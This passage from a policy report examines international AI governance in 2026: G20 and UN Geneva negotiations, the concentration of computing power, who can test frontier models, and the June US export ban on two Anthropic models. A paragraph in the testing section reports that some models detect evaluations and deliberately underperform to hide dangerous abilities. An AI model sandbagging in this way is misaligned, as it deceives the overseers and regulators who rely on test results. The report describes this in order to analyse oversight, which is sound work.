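Other members objected to South Africa's exclusion but attended anyway. Dangor said South Africa learnt of the November meeting from other members' negotiators, who said they had expressed their disapproval. In October the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called on Washington to invite South Africa to the summit, but South Africa's ambassador replied that the country had moved on, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). South Africa had not asked anyone to boycott the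 meetings.

China's agreement is better supported. G20 finance ministers met in Asheville, also in North Carolina, in the same week and could only issue a chair's statement. A footnote in the G20 (2026) text records that every member present agreed except China, which objected to four paragraphs dealing with energy trade and wars, economic imbalances and debt. China did not object to the passages on AI, including one that links the growth of economies to how readily they embrace the technology. The American presidency was willing to publish a Chinese objection, and China was willing to make one, so China's silence at Chapel Hill probably reflects real consent.

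The Asheville statement also shows that the American campaign against new bodies had limits. In it, finance ministers looked forward to a paper on responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Washington did not object to international work on AI when an existing organisation did it and the result was advice.

### What the qualifiers do

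Drafters choose their qualifiers to suit the subject. In New Delhi, states were considering new platforms and charters. The terms "take note" and "voluntary" let them stay out of these. The two Chapel Hill texts deal with regulation, where members already have laws. These texts never use "take note", but contain "applicable legal frameworks" eight times and "where appropriate" six times.

Words such as "voluntary" also predate the present American administration. Ramburuth and colleagues counted "voluntary" 30 times in the G20 leaders' declaration of 2023, eight times in 2024 and 27 times in 2025. The United States agreed to the first two declarations and boycotted the third, so the word cannot be there only to secure American agreement.

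Leaving a subject out altogether follows American participation more closely:

| | United States | China | Human rights | United Nations | "Sustainable development" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Johannesburg, November 2025 | Absent | Agreed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | Not in the draft | No |
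| Chapel Hill, September 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Only "fundamental freedoms" | No | No |

China accepted all four texts, whether or not they covered these subjects. This suggests that American objections did more than Chinese ones to remove human rights from the declarations. Four texts are a small sample, and their hosts also differed. But the choice of host does not fully explain the removal, because India had hosted the 2023 G20 summit, where leaders including the American president agreed on human rights wording for AI.

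The evidence rarely shows which government proposed a given phrase. A government that benefits from a clause did not necessarily ask for it, and only one of the four negotiations has left a draft to compare with the final text. Most of the other evidence comes from hosts describing their own success, governments justifying a refusal, or people disappointed with the outcome, and officials have little reason to mention embarrassing concessions they made.

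Critics think the qualifiers hide disagreement. Ramburuth and colleagues write that agreements are becoming more abstract and that the Johannesburg declaration "often lacks shared meaning". They quote the law professor Danny Bradlow, who calls the declaration an extreme example of a text with almost no commitments that anyone could hold a state to. Chapel Hill fits this view well because ministers from Washington and Brussels supported the same sentence on regulation but held opposite views on whether AI needs new regulators.

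The case for the qualifiers is that they keep governments talking. The United States refused the Paris text and endorsed a more heavily qualified one a year later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risks, took a similar view of the voluntary commitments companies made in New Delhi, telling Fortune he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Despite their criticism, Ramburuth and colleagues call the adoption of the Johannesburg text a massive diplomatic success and expect future negotiators to draw on it.

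Both views can be right about the same sentence, but they differ over what happens next. Wording that keeps governments negotiating is only useful if they later agree to something more demanding. So far the G20 has moved away from that on AI, saying less about rights and about access for Africa in September 2026 than in November 2025. *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (Institute for Security Studies, 2026) warns that members who stay quiet for a year so they can fight again later may find that their silence has become the baseline.

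The leaders' summit near Miami in December 2026 will be an early test of the soft wording. In October the African Union's negotiator met her American counterpart to discuss a "zero draft", the first full version of the leaders' declaration, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026). If leaders only repeat the Chapel Hill wording, that will strengthen the critics' case. A joint commitment on the attacks by rogue AI models that Virkkunen warned about would be better evidence that the soft wording had given states time to agree on something firmer.

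## What governments say they want from AI governance

A negotiated text shows what governments could all accept, which may differ from what each wanted. Their separate aims were easier to see at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, because participants didn't have to agree on a text. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event, the dialogue is not a negotiating forum and ends with a summary by its two chairs.

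### The consultation and its ranking

Governments, organisations and individuals sent the UN 1,532 written submissions before the Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's press release *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

The press release gives no figures for any group and doesn't explain the ranking. The question in the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduces in its reply, listed the seven themes in the General Assembly's resolution on the dialogue and let respondents select up to four as priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents were not asked to rank the four, so the UN presumably counted how many in each group selected each theme.

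This kind of ranking can make a small difference look large. If 90 of 100 governments select capacity-building and 85 select safety, capacity-building ranks first even though at least 75 selected both. The phrase "by your entity" may also have widened the gap, because a communications ministry runs training and broadband projects, while a university laboratory might study model safety.

The result also depends on which governments replied. The Group of 77 and China (G77), a negotiating bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members, over two thirds of the UN's membership, so capacity-building could come first among governments even if every rich government preferred safety. Governments were also a small part of the consultation. If all 193 UN members had each sent one submission, they would have accounted for about an eighth of the total.

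The ITU describes continuing the process as an area of consensus because more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, requested it. The other submitters may have had no objection and not raised the subject.

### Who mentioned human rights

In Geneva, most governments had three minutes to speak, and heads of government and representatives of groups had five, after which the microphone switched off. The UN posted machine transcripts of both days' plenaries, *Setting the Scene* (6 July) and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (7 July). The transcripts contain errors (the Chinese model Qwen appears as "Kwang"), and many of the speeches are in an interpreter's English, so individual words should be read with some caution.

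*Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares written statements on AI governance. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements of the G77, Türkiye, Japan and a group of states that promotes capacity-building did not mention human rights. The post concludes that jurisdictions disagree on whether an approach based on human rights is needed.

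The full text of the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) confirms that it omits the words "human rights". It does call for human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law, which includes human rights treaties for the states that have joined them. An EU delegate would still want the statement to mention human rights explicitly.

But Uruguay's diplomats delivered the G77 statement, and Uruguay's own statement is one of the three that name human rights. Other members also named them when speaking for themselves. India's minister listed upholding human rights among the foundations of responsible governance, and Indonesia's wanted them to be central to it. Qatar, Mozambique, Botswana and Eswatini mentioned them too. The omission from the group's statement therefore doesn't show that its members reject human rights. One or two members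 may have objected to including them, or the drafters may have wanted to keep to development.

The omission of human rights from a speech is just as hard to interpret when the speaker represents a rich democracy. In the United Nations transcript, neither the German nor the British minister used the phrase "human rights", but Germany had aligned itself with the EU statement, which contained it. Neither of the two leading AI states named human rights in its main speech. The American representative spoke of liberty and of preventing censorship, and China's minister spoke of an equal right to develop AI.

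Even the choice between the written and spoken versions of a statement can change a count of what governments say they want. The written text of the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom", in which countries pursue technological advances whatever the consequences. The official who delivered it skipped that sentence, probably to save time.

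The two chairs listed respect for human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence". The United Nations describes these as the chairs' own observations, so no government has accepted them.

### The United States and China

Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers came to Geneva. The United States took part at what Tanner and colleagues call working level, sending Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She argued that AI will improve medicine, manufacturing and education only if many people adopt it. She said governments should therefore use it in their own services and help people to trust it, partly by holding those who misuse it accountable.

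Strickland argued against regulation on the grounds that companies know what their systems can do and where development is heading, and governments do not. Officials would be writing detailed rules for technology they understand less well than the firms do, and the technology would have changed by the time the rules took effect. She called voluntary cooperation between companies and governments "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet new problems without stifling innovation. She offered other countries the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, through bilateral partnerships. She did not repeat the rejection of global governance that Michael Kratsios had voiced in New Delhi, but she proposed no role for the UN either.

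If officials know much less than companies, that can also be a reason to require outside testing, because officials can't tell whether voluntary cooperation is working. The US government has accepted part of this point in its voluntary June framework for early access to new models.

China's minister of industry told the plenary that all countries have the same right to develop AI and benefit from it, whatever their size, strength or social system. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance, and he presented Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way for poorer countries to use AI cheaply. A country with its own copy of a model can keep using it without a foreign company's permission. For many adopter states, this is a concrete offer with more immediate benefits than a seat on a committee.

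China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) that the country's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products without having to take sides. This definition suits China, whose products compete with American ones. It also addresses a real worry, because many governments buy from both countries.

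The minister spoke of frameworks, standards and norms "based on broad international consensus". Rules made by consensus require China's consent, so Beijing can support a central role for the UN at little risk to its own freedom. China also has other channels, such as its new World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai later in July, President Xi Jinping called for a "just and equitable" system of governance, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting on Global AI* (2026).

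### The European Union's common evidence

The EU put rights and evidence first, grounding its approach in international human rights law. It argued that regulation helps business because people won't adopt what they don't trust, and innovation is useless if nobody adopts it. Strickland also started from trust and adoption but concluded that governments should cooperate with companies voluntarily, while the EU concluded that governments should intervene by law where the risk is too high.

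The more original part of the European Union text is its warning that the political debate on AI is outpacing the empirical one, and that governments act, or fail to act, on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. A scientific panel that all states recognise could give them the same factual starting point, even if they then choose different laws. The EU therefore insisted that the UN's panel work free of outside pressure. The United States had voted against appointing the panel's members, so the two allies disagree about this institution as well as regulation.

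The EU offered to share its experience and wanted faster exchange of information about frontier AI. Despite its reputation as a regulator, it did not ask other countries to accept binding rules. Luc Frieden, the prime minister of Luxembourg, an EU member, went further. He told the plenary that states must be prepared to establish binding international rules "wherever voluntary principles fall short", and gave military AI as his example.

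### Access and sovereignty

India's minister wanted the world to close the "glaring capacity gaps" before expecting the Global South to take a meaningful part in governance. On this view, a country that has never trained or tested a large model may have little to contribute to expert discussions of thresholds and evaluations, even if it attends every meeting. He also wanted rules that don't stifle innovation, and he praised the UN as the foremost place to build consensus.

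In his speech, he described human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as principles reflected in India's AI summit in February. But the summit's declaration doesn't mention rights, although other documents or speeches there may have.

Indonesia's minister expressed a similar position more sharply, calling for "capacity before compliance". She asked for access to cloud computing, AI in local languages and voluntary finance. She rejected uniform rules as unfair to countries at different stages. Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment "an empty promise" and wanted developing countries to help write standards from the start. Saudi Arabia, which has money to invest, complained that two countries hold most of the world's computing power, and offered itself as a partner in reducing the gap.

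Many of these governments also want sovereignty, but they mean different things by it:

| Speaker | What sovereignty requires |
|---|---|
| China's ambassador | Freedom to choose between foreign suppliers |
| Mali's minister | The right to collect, store and analyse the country's own data |
| Portugal's minister | A model built for the national language and culture |
| Lebanon's minister | The skill to understand, secure and shape the technology it adopts |
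| The EU | An AI ecosystem of its own, with more computing capacity in Europe |

A state that buys all its models abroad could be sovereign in the Chinese ambassador's sense if it is free to choose its suppliers. It would not be sovereign in Mali's sense if the supplier kept the data. The EU's version is the most expensive, and few countries could afford it. All five speakers could support a joint call for "AI sovereignty", but the call would not specify what any of them should build or buy.

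The American offer of a full AI stack would meet some of these wishes by bringing chips and models to countries that lack them, but it would threaten others by making those countries depend on decisions in Washington. The temporary ban in June on foreign use of two Anthropic models had just shown buyers that they could lose access.

### African and small states

The argument for giving developing countries a real say in AI governance is partly about fairness. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, holds in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that AI governance "cannot be decided by a handful of large economies alone". It warns that countries may come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own data. Their people would bear the systems' errors without having a say in the design.

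Some governments also raised practical concerns about capacity. Malawi's minister said his country lacks scale but must meet the same high standards as everyone else, and he described the choice as "Accept unacceptable risks or be left behind." If a country lacks the engineers needed to meet a safety standard, it can ignore the standard or do without the technology. The Maldives has about half a million people spread over many islands, and its minister asked for long-term help with data systems and institutions before new applications. He proposed judging AI governance by whether a government on a small, distant island can use AI tools safely.

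Governments also need enough staff to take part. In the preparatory talks, the G77 asked the chairs to give governments more plenary time and to avoid simultaneous sessions, since many of its delegations are small. The programme still included up to two thematic discussions at the same time. On the second day, the chairs closed the governmental plenary and apologised to delegations that had not yet spoken.

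African governments did not all want the same kind of rules, as the two United Nations plenaries show:

| Government | How it wanted to see AI governed |
|---|---|
| Lesotho | By existing regulators in each sector, according to risk |
| Rwanda | By harmonised rules across Africa, with a new AI agency at home |
| Kenya | By a common baseline for safety, without uniform laws |
| Zimbabwe | By states recognising each other's ethics standards |
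| Mali | By an international framework that protects each state's rights over its data |
| Eswatini | By enforceable rules, both national and above the state |

Lesotho's preference is close to the one the United States brought to the G20 two months later. Eswatini's position was about as far from Lesotho's as any government's in Geneva. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and wanted rules that auditors can check and remedies that people can use.

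Rwanda and Mali could also disagree. Rwanda's minister complained that African entrepreneurs struggle to expand when every market has different rules. If Mali used its rights over data to keep that data in the country, those entrepreneurs would have one more difference to deal with. Neither minister discussed the other's position, and a regional agreement on data could probably satisfy both. Still, these African governments want different things from regulation, even though nearly all of them asked for skills, electricity and computing power.

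### Differences of order

Governments in the consultation differ on whether to put capacity-building or safety first, but they usually want both. The G77 calls safety, transparency and human oversight essential and adds that countries need concrete support to achieve them. The EU wants AI to be safe and "widely accessible". Governments can often settle this difference in priorities with money and time, because more of one aim doesn't have to mean less of the other.

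Some projects serve both safety and capacity-building. Kenya plans to train 20,000 public officers by 2027 with a course on AI governance from UNESCO and Oxford, which builds capacity and also gives the country people who can recognise an unsafe system. Cambodia asked for technical training for regulators and shared monitoring of incidents. A survey that offers safety and capacity-building as separate options can't show how much they overlap.

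"First" may mean most important or earliest. Germany's minister insisted that safety must be there from the start and "cannot be added at the end". Taken literally, this conflicts with Indonesia's "capacity before compliance". If rich states withheld technology until others accepted safety duties, and poor states refused those duties until they had the technology, each side would wait for the other.

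Indonesia's conduct suggests a milder reading of the slogan, which probably expresses resistance to obligations that others write much more than to regulation in general. The minister reported that the country already delays children's access to high-risk platforms until they are 16, and that platforms had deactivated five million accounts within five months. Her government was evidently willing to regulate before it had closed the capacity gap.

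### Conflicts over authority

The clearest real conflict, in which one government can get its way only if another doesn't, is over whether an international body may constrain a state. The United States wanted voluntary cooperation. The G77, the largest bloc of developing countries, called the UN the most legitimate forum but asked it to respect national sovereignty and "policy space", or room for governments to choose their own measures. On binding rules, then, the United States and the G77 were closer to each other than they sounded in their speeches.

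The countries that wanted more were a mixed group that included Luxembourg and Eswatini. Algeria called for a global agreement and warned that principles without mechanisms or measurable progress are not sufficient. Georgia's president wanted a "robust international legal architecture" to balance concentrated power. Bahrain was exploring a study for a global AI treaty, although it had signed the American joint statement on AI partnership less than two weeks earlier. The minister from the United Arab Emirates, which had also signed the statement, thought that institutions such as the UN could be custodians of where AI takes humanity.

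Algeria and Eswatini are on opposite sides of the dispute, though both belong to the G77. The dispute also doesn't follow the divide between rich and poor states, or between the American and Chinese groupings. A bloc that needs all its members to accept its wording tends to leave out what the most ambitious ones want, as with human rights. Neither Luxembourg nor Eswatini said which body should enforce binding rules, and support might shrink once a proposal named one.

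A second conflict is over trade restrictions. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China supports, urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. This probably refers to American limits on chip exports, among other things. The United States considers its export controls lawful, so it could accept this wording without changing them. A compromise in wording wouldn't resolve the disagreement over whether the United States may decide who buys advanced chips.

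The same group wanted AI suppliers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, especially laws on data and information security. The EU requires much the same of companies that sell in its market. But a law on "information security" can protect hospital records or help a government control what information citizens get from a chatbot, so Europeans could support the principle and still object strongly to some of the laws suppliers would have to obey.

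### Priorities as strategy

Governments also use speeches to attract investment. Kazakhstan advertised a planned site for at least a gigawatt of AI computing, Uzbekistan invited investors to build data centres on green energy, and Chile mentioned its renewable power and critical minerals. Nothing suggests these ministers were insincere about governance, but companies were in the audience, and investment may have been the most useful thing the ministers could gain from attending.

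The principles promoted by the United States and China also suit their commercial positions. Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, cites an analysis by the research institute RAND in which American language models received about 93% of visits to such services in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. Faster adoption with few new rules favours the United States, which already has most of the users, while free models and a right to choose suppliers help China attract them. Either government could sincerely hold its view and still benefit from it, but other states have reason to ask whether it would keep that view if its market share changed.

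El Salvador shows how a government can address several audiences at once. Its ambassador co-chaired the UN dialogue, and on the first day its vice president praised international cooperation there and cited the country's recent entry into Pax Silica as proof of its commitment to open governance.

Governments' statements are more convincing when they could harm the government's own interests. Chad's minister, for example, admitted that his country has no general framework for AI, which is unlikely to impress investors. More than 20 states have also nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network, named China, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among the countries taking part. The list in the United Nations transcript does not include the United States.

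A training centre requires staff and money, so these nominations are better evidence of priorities than a speech is. They also support the judgement in EJIL: Talk! that access to AI, together with the ability to govern it, is the theme most likely to produce commitments. The nominations don't settle who will pay for the larger items on the list, such as computing power. The G77 asked only for "voluntary" financing, and Pakistan and Zimbabwe backed a Global Fund for AI that did not yet exist.

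## How unequal capacity limits what states can promise

In Geneva, governments asked for capacity-building because a few countries have far more AI capacity than the rest. The same inequality weakens declarations on frontier AI. Most signatories have no frontier developers to regulate and cannot examine the models themselves, and many depend on the states whose companies they would like to see regulated.

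### What the 75% figure measures

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China has 15%, and all other countries have the remaining 10%. An AI supercomputer is a large group of specialised chips that work together to train or run AI models.

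The panel took these shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who searched news articles, company announcements and existing lists. They estimate they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. The 500 are therefore the machines outsiders could find, and some larger ones are probably missing. Pilz and colleagues still consider the national shares reliable because they checked them against other data. But the figures were 16 months old when the panel published them, and Epoch AI, which hosts the data, now labels the dataset as deprecated on its *GPU Clusters* page.

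The shares also depend on what is counted and in what unit. Each supercomputer counts toward the country where it is located, although an American company can own one abroad and a start-up in Nairobi can rent one in Virginia. The United States leads China five to one by share of computing power, but nearly eight to one (850,000 to 110,000) when Pilz and colleagues convert the machines into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The lead grows because the conversion gives more credit to chips that can do fast, low-precision arithmetic.

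A newer estimate, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), counts chips by owner. It estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. It also estimates that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their combined share from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

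| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American companies |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |

The Chinese figure by owner excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled in despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents for the smuggled chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). By a rough calculation, adding the median would raise China's share to about 8%, still far behind the United States, though the exact ratio between the two countries is quite uncertain.

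Compute is also a better measure of what a country could do with AI than of what it actually does. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Much of the rest serves cloud customers and other business uses.

### Models, spending, staff and connections

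The table's last row draws on Stanford University's AI Index, which lists 107 notable models. The United States and China produced 88% of them. Their share of frontier models is probably higher, because "notable" is a broader label than "frontier". The United Nations panel writes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. It also reports that private companies produced 91% of the notable models, so even the American and Chinese governments have to persuade or compel companies to carry out what they promise.

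Other countries are unlikely to catch up with the United States soon by building data centres. Five large American companies expect to spend about $770 billion on capital projects in 2026, around three times the combined spending in the rest of the world. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government systems cost about $600 million each. Several middle powers plan very large sites, including ones in Abu Dhabi and the Indian state of Gujarat, but these projects often depend on American chips or partners.

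Skilled staff are harder to count than chips, but the panel judges that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI and adapt their rules to them, so the shortage is not confined to poor countries. A more basic obstacle is lack of internet access. According to a figure cited by Tanner and colleagues, 2.2 billion people are still offline.

Even people with internet access may get much worse AI tools. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A government there could endorse a declaration on safe AI in hospitals and then find that the available models are not safe to use in Tigrinya.

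### Testing duties that cost most signatories nothing

If a declaration asked governments to require developers to give outside testers a month's access to each frontier model before release, several large companies in the United States would lobby against it because it would delay their products. Rwanda, whose ministers signed the Seoul statement on frontier risks, has no companies that train such models, so its government would have nothing to enforce and would face no opposition from industry.

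A long list of signatures under such a text is therefore weak evidence of how many governments would accept a burden for the sake of safety, because most of them would be approving a duty for somebody else. They may still care a great deal about the rule, since an unsafe model could harm Rwandans as much as Americans. But support from states without developers can't make up for a missing American or Chinese signature, because those two governments would have to carry out most of what the text requires.

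Promises to share computing power have the same problem, because the burden would fall on the states that have it, for the benefit of those that lack it. A declaration that combined testing with sharing, as many developing countries would like, would place both burdens mainly on the United States and China.

Among the middle powers, France has Mistral, the United Arab Emirates has its Falcon models, and South Korea and India have their own projects. Their governments would probably accept a testing duty more readily if it applied only to models larger than those their companies build. They therefore have a reason to argue about the threshold even when they agree with the principle of testing.

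Duties on AI users spread costs differently from duties on developers. If every hospital had to test an AI system before using it, Malawi would pay more in proportion to its means than the United States would. An adopter state can therefore support strict rules for frontier developers and resist modest ones for users without contradicting itself. This helps explain Indonesia's call for "capacity before compliance."

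### Promises that few governments can check

To check whether a developer has tested a model properly, an outside body needs access to the model, tests the developer did not choose, and people who can interpret the results. According to the United Nations panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Companies largely design their own models' safety evaluations, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

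Testing has also become harder for those who do have access. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Some models can detect when they are being tested and may then hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose. One remedy is to look for signs of deception in the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. But outsiders can do this with a proprietary model only if the company gives them much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets.

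The clearest example of a government body with such a role is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and agreed in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the executive order of June 2026, which gives the government up to 30 days' early access to new models, does not mention testing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and it is unclear whether CAISI will examine the models the government receives under the order.

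The United Kingdom and Japan also have government institutes for AI safety. In China, the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads an effort to build shared tests for large models. These bodies have relevant expertise, but that alone doesn't give a government the right to examine another country's unreleased models. To test an unreleased American model, a British evaluator needs the company's cooperation and, as became clear in June, may also need the American government's permission.

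States that cannot test frontier models themselves have to rely on reports by the developers or the developers' governments. If Brazil gave up something it valued in return for an American promise to test these models, it could not verify for itself whether the United States had kept the promise. Brazil would therefore have good reason to offer little, and the United States would lose little by making a vague promise. Vague declarations are a natural result, although governments also have other reasons for writing them.

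Governments could pool the work. The panel suggests regional safety institutes and temporary postings of technical experts to regulators. Ten African governments could share one team of evaluators much more easily than they could share a frontier laboratory, though the team would still need access to the models.

### Eighteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were subject to export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed it could bypass Mythos's safeguards, and that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

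The letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic turned off both models for all customers, Americans included, presumably because it could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest. Its older models stayed available. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), the government later let some users regain access to Mythos 5, then lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

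*Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*, from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that the order applied even to customers and employees from allies such as Britain and Canada. A hospital in Manchester or a ministry in Ottawa that had built a service on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight, through no fault of its own and with no one to appeal to.

This kind of dependence reduces a state's bargaining power even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a government that relies on American models wants a declaration with strict duties for American companies. If the talks fail, the United States still has its models. The other government could lose access to them, and a replacement might be worse or might come from China, so it may ask for less.

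The order was a reaction to a security worry, however, not an attempt to win concessions over a declaration, and it hurt Anthropic's American customers too. It is evidence of what Washington can do, but not of a plan to use that ability in negotiations. Using it also conflicts with the American aim of selling chips and models abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the ban showed the export strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* warned that the government had signalled it could cut off access at any time for reasons it need not disclose.

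### Access for trusted partners

The G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order. They discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), which cites Reuters. At the meeting, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set international rules, and Canada agreed.

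For a G7 member, such an arrangement would be better than a ban without warning. But it would also make access depend on being trusted, and the United States would presumably decide who is. A partner that wanted to keep its access would have one more reason not to press for rules that the United States opposes. Tanner and colleagues report that France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions, but most of the countries that a trusted-partner system would affect were not there.

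Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will sell different versions of the same AI system to different countries. If that happens, two governments could endorse the same sentence on frontier AI even though one has never had access to the models it describes.

Several allies had started looking for alternatives before the order. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, describes a European package of 3 June for home-grown chips and cloud services, a Canadian strategy published the next day with public money for AI infrastructure, and an alliance between Canada and Germany that led the Canadian company Cohere to announce it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said when introducing the European plans that "We can not afford to depend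 on others" for technology that hospitals and energy grids need.

Yet the ban did not stop the EU, Germany and the Netherlands from moving closer to the United States, which had imposed it. On 25 and 26 June, with the controls still in force, they were among the ten new partners that joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on supply chains. They may have thought the ban would soon end, valued secure supplies of chips and minerals more than access to two models, or seen no better option.

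The United States also depends on a few foreign companies that it can't easily replace. The Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the market for the most advanced chip-making machines, and Taiwan's TSMC has a similar share of leading-edge chip production. This gives the Netherlands bargaining power that Tanzania and Bolivia lack, and this difference among dependent states may matter more than the one between North and South.

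### A gap in skills or a gap in power

One view is that the gap is mainly in skills and money, and that assistance can close much of it. In 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a training network and a global fund. The United Nations panel adds joint doctoral programmes, cheap access to commercial models and credits for computing power. Its best example is from India, where AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes and saved thousands of those at risk from preventable blindness. The screening worked because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it found. India needed those clinics, their staff and follow-up care more than a frontier model of its own.

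Assistance has a mixed record, though. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of advocacy by the broadband commission that the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. The commission could urge governments and companies to build networks but could not require them to. A well-financed fund might do better, but rich states would first have to pay into it.

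The opposing view is that the gap is one of power. A country can have trained staff and fast connections and still use models whose safeguards, prices and terms others set. The panel accepts part of this argument by distinguishing access to AI from the capacity to influence how companies develop it. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva, Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give developing countries more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

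A technical standard can specify how to test a model and what result counts as good enough, and companies often follow it to gain customers even where no law requires it. The advisory body counted three AI standards from the main international bodies in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It said these standards had no agreed definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". If a declaration promises "safe" AI without defining the term, the engineers who write the tests may end up defining it.

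China has prepared for this work better than most. Stokel-Walker reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is leading an ITU effort to turn a standard for testing large models, adopted in March 2025, into a shared testing system. A new ITU group on AI in robots also has Chinese leadership. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, said of his Chinese colleagues that "they have planned it, they have organized themselves".

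His remark also partly supports the first view. China gained influence in these groups by training people and sending them to meetings, and other countries could do the same on a smaller scale with outside help. Trained evaluators would also help adopter states check promises, if they had access to the models.

The June ban suggests that skills and money are not enough, since Britain, Canada and Japan have plenty of both and lost access along with everyone else. A training programme would not protect Malawi from such a ban either. No realistic amount of assistance would give most states a frontier developer, so testing duties would still fall on very few of them.

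### Models that anyone may download

An open-weight model offers some protection. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and adapt it. A health ministry that built a service on such a model could keep patients' data on its own machines, and an order like the one of 12 June would not shut the service down.

The protection covers only the version that the ministry has already downloaded. The ministry still has to buy chips to run the model, most of which come from companies under American export law, and it depends on the developer to release the next version. Chinese companies are the main source of strong open-weight models. The US government accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American ones, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in July that open source "is not open season on American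 IP". The supply of these models could become part of the dispute between the United States and China.

Open weights also make some promises easier to check. Any government with capable staff can examine an open model directly, test it in its own languages and publish the results without asking the developer. But governments can't do this with the closed American models that the June order covered, and evaluators can't tell from the weights alone what data the developer used.

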